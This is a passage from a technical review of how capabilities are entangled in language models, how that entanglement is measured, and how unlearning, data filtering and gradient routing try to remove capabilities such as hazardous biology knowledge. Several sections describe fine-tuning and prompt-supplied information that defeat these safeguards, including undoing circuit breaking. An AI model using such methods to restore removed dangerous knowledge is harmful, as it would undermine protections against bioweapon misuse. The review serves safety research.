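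Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture, but their experiment can't establish that, because every model they trained learned at least four languages. The overlap between the features of other languages and those of English also rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English text increased, and the team attributes the shared space partly to the composition of the data.

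They also trained four smaller models with 4 layers. Features in these models were about equally multilingual in every layer, which the team takes as a sign that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But the team trained the smaller models on translated short stories instead of web text, so size was not the only difference.

Entropy shows where features are active, but not what depends on them. The team found more direct evidence of entanglement when they fine-tuned a model on German. Some of the features that changed most were for Arabic, which suggests that the two languages use overlapping parts of the model's space.

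### How early shared concepts appear

If training favors reuse because separate solutions are wasteful, a model might begin with separate concepts for each language and merge them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B (copies of the model saved at different points in training).

They used the concept patching of Dumas and colleagues, but excluded the answer's language from the languages they averaged over, which removes the main flaw in the original set-up. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". Patching in an average for "mill", taken from Spanish–English and Polish–Russian prompts, makes the model answer "moulin", French for "mill".

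For most pairs of languages, even early in training, patching in a concept produced the expected word at least as often as asking the model to translate it. Concepts taken from English alone gave similar results at most checkpoints, so there was little sign of a long stage in which the model had separate concepts for each language.

Some of the advantage of patching comes from changing which meaning the model chose, rather than from better translation. When asked to translate the French word "avocat", the model could answer "avocado", but patching in the average from other languages shifted its answer to the expected "attorney". In those languages, the word for the profession presumably does not also mean the fruit.

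Patching also helped most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, which matches the order of their shares in the training text. Körner and colleagues suggest that this reflects how well each language connects to the shared concepts.

These results come mainly from one training run and cover only nouns. EuroLLM's training data included translated sentence pairs throughout, so the experiment can't show that shared concepts would appear as early without them. In the last tenth of training, the developers added translations between languages other than English, and translation accuracy rose. But they also increased the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%, which may explain some of the improvement.

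### Similar structure without joint training

Huh and colleagues' main claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that networks with different training data and objectives converge on the same representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The claim is about different networks rather than different parts of one network. Its name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects on a cave wall, with images and text as two kinds of shadow.

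Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models. The similarity score was the average fraction of an item's nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which would mean fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

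Whether models' representations converge seems to depend on how similarity is measured. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that larger vision and language models generally represent the relations between items more similarly than smaller ones do. The similarity is weaker, and size makes less difference, when the test also requires distances to match.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis across languages in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They compared nine models, each trained on about a gigabyte of text in a single language. The models shared no weights or training text, and the team found at most 0.1% English in the non-English text.

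The team ran translated sentences through pairs of models and calculated a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. The score is 1 when two models arrange the sentences in the same way relative to one another, even if one arrangement is rotated. The average was 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 when the team shuffled the pairs. In five models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups, the averages were 0.71 and 0.18. Similarity increased with the amount of training text and was higher for languages with similar grammar.

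The next step was to find the rotation. Let *X* contain one model's activations for a set of sentences, and *Y* the other model's activations for their translations. The team looked for the matrix *W* that minimises

‖*XW* − *Y*‖², subject to *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* = *I*

The condition allows *W* to rotate or mirror the space but not to stretch it, so the angles between sentence activations stay the same. On sentences not used to find *W*, the closest activation in the second model belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Mappings that could also stretch the space reached only 81%.

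Finally, Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model could use another's activations. They took the English model's activations for a country in a prompt about its capital, rotated them, and inserted them into the German model as it processed a prompt about a different country. This made the first country's capital more likely in 85% of cases. Activations from the German model itself had the same effect in 98% of cases, and random activations in about 50%. For four other languages, the rotated activations had this effect in at least 66% of cases.

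The paper calls this flipping the prediction, but its score counts any rise in probability, even when the model's top answer stays the same. The team also chose the starting layer for patching separately for each language to get the best results. The experiment still shows that the German model can use information from the English one, but not how often its answer changes.

These findings support the premise that texts in different languages pose many of the same problems. Separately trained models also develop similar representations, so joint training need not be the reason French and German have similar representations in a multilingual model. This kind of similarity does not imply entanglement, since it also occurs between separate networks, which are not entangled.

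Joint training may matter because it can lead a model to represent both languages along the same directions, so the same components can process both. But a network could also keep two copies of the same structure, one rotated relative to the other, and Blum and colleagues' results suggest that training can lead to either outcome. In preliminary work, Zhou and colleagues joined two monolingual models into a bilingual system that came close to a jointly trained one. If this result holds up, a system could handle two languages without learning them in the same weights.

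### Learning the same skill twice

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training tends to produce duplication instead of reuse. The paper calls the result a fractured entangled representation, in which the network solves one problem with several disconnected mechanisms (fracture) and behaviours that should be independent affect one another (entanglement). If this is right, capabilities can become entangled even when a network reuses very little.

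Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A tiny network drew each picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the software created variations of the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues call this search open-ended because it had no fixed target, and the term does not refer to training data.

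One of the pictures is a nearly symmetrical skull. The team took a network with the same architecture but random weights and trained it to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method. The two pictures look identical, but the bred network represents the symmetry early and uses it for both halves of the skull, while the trained network has no symmetrical representation until its final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

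Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem because they learn everything in parallel. Calculus requires arithmetic, but a model encounters both before it is good at either, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic just for calculus. As possible evidence, they report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but it may have either a single procedure for addition or separate procedures that all work.

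A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has two mechanisms, because a single mechanism can work better on some inputs than on others. The skull comparison is more direct evidence, but having a target wasn't the only difference between the two networks. Visitors may have favoured symmetrical pictures from the start, and the software grew its networks from small ones.

More importantly, each network learned to draw one picture, which is about as narrow as training data can be. Kumar and colleagues propose, as future work, training one network on two, four, eight or many more skulls. They think more examples might unify the representation or might only add to the duplication. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to how networks forget old skills when they learn new ones, but it also uses Picbreeder networks.

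### Reasons to expect more specialisation

Broad training data could also make capabilities easier to separate. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that training on sufficiently diverse tasks leads networks to learn disentangled representations, in which each underlying factor of the data is separate from the others. If so, broad data would increase reuse of these factors while reducing accidental overlap. Two tasks could both use the factor for quantity, for example, without interfering with each other through unrelated factors.

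Blum and colleagues' findings about languages may also apply to subjects. Legal text, for example, is easy to recognise, and recognising it helps a model predict the next words. If subjects behave like languages, training would favour separate representations under these conditions. Han and colleagues found that kinds of reasoning separate clearly in large models but only weakly in GPT-2 small, which fits this view, although those models differ in size as well as in data.

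The effect of breadth on superposition is just as hard to predict. Suppose a network stores *n* features as directions of length 1 in a space with *d* dimensions, where *n* is larger than *d*. If we add up the squared cosines between one feature and all the others, the average over features is at least

*n*/*d* − 1

With 4,000 dimensions, 8,000 features have an average total overlap of at least 1, and 16,000 have at least 3. Broader data presumably contains more concepts worth storing, which would increase the number of features. But reusing features reduces that number, and with it the network's need for superposition, because a concept that matters in ten subjects then needs one direction instead of ten.

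### Varying breadth at a fixed size

The most direct test would be to train models of the same size on the same amount of text, vary how many subjects the text covers, and measure how entangled one capability is. A limited search found no such experiment.

Some studies vary the diversity of training data but measure performance rather than sharing or entanglement. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained models on 100,000 words and varied how many children's data the words came from. Doubling the number of children improved predictions of new text by about 0.09 bits per word but had no clear effect on the main grammar test. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied how many sentence templates each fact appeared in. Models trained on few templates generalised poorly. When the researchers gave such a model the token vectors of one trained on many templates,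 the rest of the network could learn to generalise even from data with few templates. Neither result shows whether changing one capability would damage another.

Any such test is harder to interpret if the total amount of text is fixed, because each added subject leaves less text for the others. One solution would be to give every model the same text on virology and cell biology, and fill the remainder with either one other subject or fifty. Researchers could then remove the virology knowledge from each model and compare the damage to cell biology. The damage should be greater in the model trained on fifty other subjects if breadth causes entanglement, and smaller if diverse tasks disentangle representations. Repeating the experiment with larger models would test the role of capacity, since any entanglement caused by limited capacity should decrease as the models grow.

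## How to measure a capability's entanglement with the rest of a network

To compare how entangled virology and cell biology are in different models, researchers first choose data to represent each capability. They use terms from work on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability. The forget set represents what the model should lose, which for virology could be papers about viruses. The retain set represents what it should keep and could be general web text. The adjacent set represents the knowledge it should keep that is closest to what it should lose, and could be cell-biology textbooks.

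### Distance between clouds of activations

One approach turns each text into a point by averaging one layer's activations over the text's tokens. If the points for the forget set cluster far from those for the retain set, entanglement is low by this measure.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, divide the spread within the two clouds by the separation between them. Their measure is now known as the variance entanglement score:

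(*V<sub>R</sub>* + *V<sub>F</sub>*) / ½(‖*μ<sub>R</sub>* − *μ*‖² + ‖*μ<sub>F</sub>* − *μ*‖²)

Here *μ<sub>R</sub>* and *μ<sub>F</sub>* are the means of the retain and forget points, and *μ* is the mean of all the points. *V<sub>R</sub>* and *V<sub>F</sub>* are the average squared distances of the retain and forget points from their own group's mean.

Suppose the activations have one dimension, with retain points at 1 and 3 and forget points at 5 and 7. The group means are 2 and 6, the overall mean is 4, and every point is 1 away from its group's mean. The score is (1 + 1) / (½(4 + 4)) = 0.5. If the forget points are at 2 and 4 instead, their mean is 3 and the overall mean is 2.5, so the score rises to (1 + 1) / (½(0.25 + 0.25)) = 8.

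Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares points with a similarity function called a kernel. A common choice is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the retain set + average similarity within the forget set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The squared Wasserstein distance between two clouds of points is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one have to move to form the other. In one dimension, computing it only requires sorting both sets of points and pairing them in order. The sliced version projects high-dimensional clouds onto many random lines, calculates the distance on each line and averages the results.

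The table compares the three measures for retain points at 1 and 3, with σ = 1.

| Forget points | Variance entanglement score | MMD² | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 16 |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| −2 and 6 | infinite | 1.06 | 9 |

The measures give different results for the last row. The forget points lie on either side of the retain points, so the two groups are easy to tell apart, but they have the same mean. The variance score therefore divides by zero and rates them as completely entangled.

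Each measure also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Repeating the retain points a thousand times doesn't move either cloud, but it shifts the overall mean and roughly halves the variance score for forget points at 5 and 7. Moving the forget points from 5 and 7 to 2 and 4 reduces MMD² by a factor of 5 when σ = 1, but by a factor of 15 when σ = 10.

Similar disagreements appear with real data. Zhao and colleagues studied the activations just before the output layer in image classifiers. They ranked the training images by distance from the overall mean and took three forget sets of 3,000 images each from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the variance score rose from 964 for the least entangled set to 3,877 for the most entangled, while MMD² changed by less than 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues count this as agreement because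 both measures moved in the expected directions, but by MMD the three sets were almost equally entangled.

Their "high" entanglement is also only relative. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, the most entangled of these sets scored 1,612, while forget sets chosen by how strongly the network had memorised the images scored between 14,737 and 32,786.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, applied all three measures to six small language models they had trained to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. They averaged each text's final-layer activations and scaled the result to length 1. They summed kernels of five widths to depend less on any single width. For the Wasserstein distance, they used 512 random lines. The three measures agreed on which of these models separated biology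 more from other subjects.

These scores become less trustworthy when training targets them directly. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adds a term to several unlearning methods that pushes forget activations away from retain activations. In one test, this reduced a variance-based entanglement score from 92.2 to 11.1. But adding 100 to both forget points in the example above would reduce their score from 8 to almost zero, and later layers could still process them with the same components. Tang and Khanna report better unlearning in all 25 combinations of method and test, so their training probably did more than shift the activations in this way.

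### Overlap between lists of important units

The Jaccard index is the overlap measure that Brinkmann and colleagues applied to grammatical features. For lists *A* and *B*, it is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two lists of 100 neurons have 20 in common, together they contain 180 different neurons. Their Jaccard index is therefore 20/180, or 11%, even though each list shares 20% of its neurons with the other.

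The difference is larger with three lists. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons for mathematical reasoning, code and general text. Of the attention neurons (individual dimensions of an attention head's output) on at least one list, 26.4% were on all three. For MLP neurons, the figure was 8.5%. If the lists are equally long, 26.4% means that all three share between 35% and 52% of each list. The MLP figure rose with longer lists, as overlap did for Han and colleagues.

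Some methods need two cut-offs, one for the length of each example's list and one for how many of those lists a unit must appear on. Li and Subramani's high coverage for components depended on requiring a component to appear on only half of the lists. When it had to appear on every list, average coverage under EAP-IG fell to 38.5%. For neurons, coverage was close to zero once they had to appear on 85% of the lists, so measuring overlap at that cut-off would mean comparing almost empty circuits.

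A statistical test can show that an overlap follows a pattern without showing that it is large. To test whether grouping tasks by domain matters, Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between overlap within and across domains. The test does not show whether a 3% overlap between two domains is small enough for a developer to remove one safely.

The Jaccard index also gives every unit the same weight, so a shared neuron that accounts for half of a capability counts the same as one that barely qualified for inclusion.

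### Damage to other capabilities

Cross-damage measures how much one capability degrades when researchers ablate the components for another. Ablating the components for capability A can damage B more than ablating those for B damages A, whereas the Jaccard index is the same in both directions. The numbers below are invented.

| Ablated components | Loss in malware writing | Loss in ordinary programming |
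|---|---|---|
| Those for malware writing | 40 points | 25 points |
| Those for ordinary programming | 38 points | 45 points |

A developer who wants to remove malware writing would look at the first row, where a 40-point drop in malware writing comes with a 25-point drop in ordinary programming. Li and Subramani's specificity gap is the difference between the numbers in a column, which is 40 − 38 = 2 points for malware writing and 45 − 25 = 20 points for programming. In this example, malware writing depends on nearly everything that programming needs, while programming depends less on what malware writing needs.

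Removing any large set of components may do some damage. Li and Subramani therefore use their random sets as a baseline and define necessity as

(accuracy after ablating the random set − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / original accuracy

Suppose accuracy on malware tasks starts at 80%. Ablating the random set lowers it to 70%, while ablating the circuit lowers it to 40%. The circuit's necessity is then (70 − 40)/80, or 0.375.

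A small drop in accuracy can be misleading when a model was never good at a task. On a four-option test, a model that starts at 30% can lose only about 5 points before it reaches chance, even if the ablation removes the capability entirely.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used cross-damage to study how well capabilities separate, and selective pruning to remove them. Selective pruning deletes neurons that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Each neuron's score is

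*I*<sub>forget</sub> / (*I*<sub>retain</sub> + ε)

where *I* is the neuron's importance for a set, usually its average absolute activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 0.9 and 0.6 scores only 1.5, so it stays longer even though it is more active on code.

Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of a model's MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after every step, because other neurons can take over from deleted ones. In the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, reducing accuracy at predicting code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When they reduced code accuracy by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, as one would expect if similar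 capabilities share more neurons.

They also compared MLP neurons with attention neurons. The table shows the largest difference they found between the loss on code and the loss on general text.

| Model | Pruning MLP neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 points | 28.4 points |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 points | 41.7 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 points | 46.6 points |
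| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 points | 41.5 points |

MLP neurons were more specialised in three of the four models, which fits the lower overlap that *RACE* found for them. Pythia is also the only one of the four trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected the opposite. The models differ in other ways, including their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

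In LLaMA-2-7B, selectively pruning 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons also lowered the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. However, the model made few toxic comments to begin with, and the study did not test whether further training could restore a pruned ability.

Like the localizers for language and reasoning, the pruning score measures how active a neuron is, but a very active neuron may have little influence on the output.

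### Overlap between gradients

Gradients can reveal overlap in the weights. If *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>B</sub>* are the average gradients of the model's error on capabilities *A* and *B*, their cosine is

*g<sub>A</sub>*·*g<sub>B</sub>* / (‖*g<sub>A</sub>*‖ ‖*g<sub>B</sub>*‖)

This is the dot product from Blum and colleagues' experiments, adjusted for the gradients' lengths, so a positive value again means that a small step that harms *A* also harms *B*.

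Measures of weight importance don't show whether the two capabilities' gradients for a weight have the same sign. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for capabilities *A* and *B* are *g<sub>A</sub>* = (3, 4) and *g<sub>B</sub>* = (3, −4). The cosine is (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28, so a small gradient step that harms *A* slightly improves *B*. But if importance is the absolute size of the gradient, the two weights have importances of 3 and 4 for both capabilities, and the overlap is complete. Unlearning *A* with small gradient steps might spare *B*, while deleting either weight could harm both.

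The cosine can also be misleading after training. If a model has fully converged on an equal mixture of *A* and *B*, their average gradients cancel out, so unless both are zero, the cosine is −1 however many components the capabilities share. Large models learn from far more than two sources and seldom converge completely, but partial cancellation could still hide an overlap. Researchers can avoid this cancellation by squaring each weight's gradient for every example before averaging, although this again discards the gradient's direction.

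Even an accurate cosine describes only one small step. Unlearning usually takes many, and the gradients change along the way.

### The retain-forget trade-off

The retain-forget trade-off is the measure closest to what a developer wants to know. It is how much performance a model loses on the retain set for a given loss on the forget set. Developers measure it by actually removing the capability, so they don't have to assume which layer or unit matters.

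Wybitul and colleagues ran each unlearning method with four to six settings and recorded how much each run raised the model's error on the forget and retain sets. They then drew a curve through the best runs, those for which no other run raised the forget error more while raising the retain error less. They compared models by the rise in retain error at the point on each curve where the forget error, measured as the average negative log-probability per token, had risen by 0.4. A rise of 0.4 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens has fallen by about a third. Models with lower entanglement scores generally had smaller rises in retain error.

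Such a curve depends on both the model and the unlearning method. In this study, one method raised the retain error only about a hundredth as much as another. Researchers can therefore compare two models only if they use the same unlearning method on both.

A high forget error can also mean that the model has broken down rather than lost its knowledge of biology. The team stopped each run shortly after the forget error passed that of a model trained without the biology articles.

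Zhao and colleagues reduce the trade-off to one number. They compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set, and calculate

(1 − *d*<sub>forget</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>retain</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>test</sub>)

where each *d* is the difference in accuracy between the two models on one set of data. With differences of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the result is about 0.81. A perfect match gives 1.

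But a model can score well without forgetting anything. For the least entangled forget set from CIFAR-10, the original network scored 0.944 and the best unlearning method 0.952. The retrained network could presumably still recognise most of the removed images because it had learned from similar ones. For the most entangled set, the original network scored 0.759 and the best method 0.908. The score therefore depends both on how well a method works and on how much there was to forget. Computing it also requires retraining the network, which takes too much compute for large language models.

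The trade-off depends strongly on what the retain set contains. *TOFU* (2024) made models forget facts about some invented authors. Performance then fell sharply on questions about the other invented authors, and less on questions about real authors. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also found that damage decreases with distance in meaning from the forget set, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same for distance between activations. A retain set of general web text could therefore make unlearning look almost harmless even if it ruined a model's knowledge of closely related subjects. A separate curve for the adjacent set would reveal this damage.

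### Choices that every measure leaves open

Every measure depends on how well the data represent the capability. Pochinkov and Schoots point out that their method works only when a dataset neatly captures the capability to be removed. Even for code, they excluded only text labelled as coming from GitHub, so their general text probably still contained some code. Predicting the next token of a program is also a different task from writing a program that works.

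It is often unclear whether a dataset represents knowledge or a skill. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) aims to remove one skill and keep another, but most forget sets consist of texts or facts. A model could lose its facts about viruses and still plan an experiment if the prompt supplied those facts. Pochinkov and Schoots similarly ask whether pruning removes a model's understanding of programming or only its ability to handle prompts formatted like code.

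Measures based on activations also depend on which layer is used. Zhao and colleagues used the layer before the output, and Wybitul and colleagues used the final layer. But in many models, the representations of different languages overlap most in the middle layers and separate again near the output. Measuring at the final layer would make French and Chinese look more separate than they are in the middle layers. The same could be true of biology and chemistry.

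A control pair shows how much of a difference is specific to the capability. Wybitul and colleagues measured the separation between the retain and adjacent sets, which their training had treated alike, so it should have stayed about the same across the six models. It increased by roughly a quarter to a third as much as the separation between the retain and forget sets. They suspect this happened because articles on subjects such as medicine contain biology that the article labels don't capture. Without the control pair, the entire increase in separation between the retain and forget sets would have looked specific to biology.

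Scores from different measures can't be compared directly because they have different units and ranges, and some of them fall as entanglement rises.

| Measure | Range | More entanglement means |
|---|---|---|
| Variance entanglement score | 0 to infinity | A higher score |
| MMD² with the kernel above | 0 to 2 | A lower score |
| Squared sliced Wasserstein distance | 0 upwards, in squared units of activation | A lower score |
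| Jaccard index | 0 to 1 | A higher score |
| Cross-damage | Percentage points of accuracy | More damage |
| Cosine between gradients | −1 to 1 | A higher score |
| Retain-forget trade-off | Increase in retain error at a fixed forget error | A larger increase |

Wybitul and colleagues divide each score by that of their most entangled model, which removes the units. The resulting ratios help rank models on one measure, but the same ratio can mean different things on different measures. In the one-dimensional example, moving the forget points from 5 and 7 to 2 and 4 changed the variance score and the Wasserstein distance each by a factor of 16, but changed MMD² by a factor of 5.

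### Entanglement between facts in the data

Some researchers use "entanglement" to mean connections between facts in a body of text, not shared components in a network. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) present SKEB, a framework for predicting which facts a model will still reveal after unlearning. They made a graph of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events in the Harry Potter books, and connected those that appeared in the same chapter. They made another graph of US senators between 2000 and 2010 from Wikipedia articles.

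They calculated nine scores for each prompt, based on the entities it mentions and the connections between them. Only one helped to predict whether models would recall the facts once they had accounted for the others:

sum over all entities *n* of freq(*n*) × 0.85<sup>hops(*n*)</sup>

Here freq(*n*) is how often the prompt mentions the entity, and hops(*n*) is the number of steps in the graph to the nearest of a set of central entities. A prompt that mentions Harry, who is central, and a character two steps from the nearest central entity, once each, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

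The formula uses nothing from the model, so the score may help predict entanglement in a network but doesn't measure it. Two facts could appear together in many chapters but depend on different neurons. Facts that rarely appear together can also share a neuron. The one for "John" helps name both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, which few texts are likely to mention together. Another problem is that the score is close to a count of the names in the prompt, since each mention adds at most 1. The paper reports a score of 71.2 for one prompt, which would require at least 72 mentions under this formula, so the published scores may come from a different calculation.

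Shah and colleagues tested two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. One trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. The other uses gradient ascent to lower the probability of the text to be forgotten, and penalizes changes to other outputs.

| Model | Correlation between a prompt's score and factual recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
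| After training on generic text | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Models recall well-connected facts more often than less connected ones before unlearning, but less often after gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share more parameters with other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages them repeatedly. This would link entanglement in the data to entanglement in the network, but they did not examine the parameters. The correlation of −0.25 is also weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variance.

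Rewriting prompts to name more or fewer entities tested whether the relationship is causal. Adding names raised recall from 11% to 69% after training on generic text, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Removing names lowered recall from 74% to 12% after training on generic text and raised it from 37% to 62% after gradient ascent. These changes match the signs of the correlations.

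However, the rewrites also changed how much information the prompts contained. One rewrite took a sentence about Hermione protecting her friends and added the names of the friends, the spell, the place and the battle. The model could have repeated some of these facts from the prompt.

Other results don't fit the reversal. Before the rewrites, the gradient-ascent models' recall was 37% on high-scoring prompts and 13% on low-scoring ones. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, yet they raised recall after gradient ascent by 5 to 17 points compared with direct questions, in all eight combinations of model and subject.

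Shah and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict, before unlearning, whether a prompt would produce the fact. On prompts held out from training, the best classifier ranked a prompt that produced the fact above one that didn't 83% of the time (chance is 50%). But the classifiers were also given the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the prompt's style. A third of the responses came from models that had not unlearned anything, which should be easier to distinguish. When they trained a simpler classifier on one subject and tested it on the other, it ranked the prompts correctly 65–69% of the time.

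*PreUnlearn* uses a similar approach to predict how much unlearning will damage other knowledge. It relies mostly on comparisons between the forget set and the evaluation text, such as the distance between their centres and their similarity in wording, and needs no gradients or unlearned model. Its predictions were accurate enough to rank forget sets by expected damage, which could help developers decide which removals to test most carefully.

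## Training a network so that one capability can be taken out

A developer can also try to keep a capability separate during training. One way is to leave out the data that teaches it. Another is to control which weights learn from that data, so that the developer can delete those weights later.

### Leaving the data out

Data filtering means training a model from scratch without the documents that teach the unwanted capability. It is the usual standard for comparison, because knowledge that a model never acquired can't remain hidden in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varied how much biology text they filtered out.

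The filters targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. The questions are harmless stand-ins for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Both filters used key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The stronger filter dropped every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. In the final phase, the weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

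Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where chance is 25%, so the team also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models performed at chance on this version. The team saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology, but this result doesn't extend to harmless biology, which is harder to protect.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text.

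These attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so an attacker could probably run them for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests.

Filtering had much less effect when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read a biology abstract and apply it, presumably because they had learned to do so from other text. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the information.

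### Gradient routing

Filtering also depends on finding the relevant documents. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that can work even when some of those documents are unlabeled. The method controls which weights each training example updates, so that a capability is concentrated in a chosen part of the network, which the developer then deletes.

In their version, a layer with output *a* passes on

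*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. The sum is always equal to *a*, so the model's prediction doesn't change. The gradient that reaches the weights behind *a*, however, is multiplied by *m*. If *m* is 1, those weights learn from the example as usual. If *m* is 0, they help with the prediction but learn nothing from it. For a virology paper, a developer could set *m* to 1 for a few reserved neurons and 0 for the others in the same layer.

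If a developer has labels for the unwanted data, it might seem simpler to delete that data. Cloud and colleagues answer that routing also captures related material without labels, an effect they call absorption. They explain it as follows:

1. The labelled examples create useful features in the reserved part of the network.
2. These features are also active on related examples without labels, and reduce the model's errors there.
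3. The remaining errors give the rest of the network less reason to learn the same features.

In one experiment, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in a model with 303 million parameters. The output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention trees or forests. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but made the model worse at other stories. When all of them were labeled, the effect of filtering held up best under retraining.

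The largest test used a model with 700 million parameters. The team routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the neurons had become important for nearly everything. The team then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. Its error was then 0.18 higher on biology papers than before the deletion, and 0.03 higher on web text.

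An increase of 0.18 in loss makes the correct tokens about 17% less probable on average. Almost all of the increase remained when the team excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the damage went beyond those tokens. The damage before fine-tuning shows a risk of absorption, in which the reserved neurons can also take over features that other subjects need.

### Selective Gradient Masking

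Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They were concerned about labelling errors, and calculated that only 44% of the material flagged by the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* was hazardous.

The method has three steps. Before training, the developer reserves part of each layer: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP neurons (out of 2,048 or 4,096, depending on the model). During training, the developer treats each example according to its label.

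| Training example | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row of the table prepares the network for this, because the other weights have already had to work without the reserved ones. The method blocks updates to the weights themselves because blocking gradients at a layer's output would also change how earlier layers learn.

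The first experiment removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, the method removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter would have. It also gave a better trade-off between keeping English and removing Spanish than a filter that missed the same 1%. The resulting model's English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

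The team also measured how much the remaining weights learned from unlabelled Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

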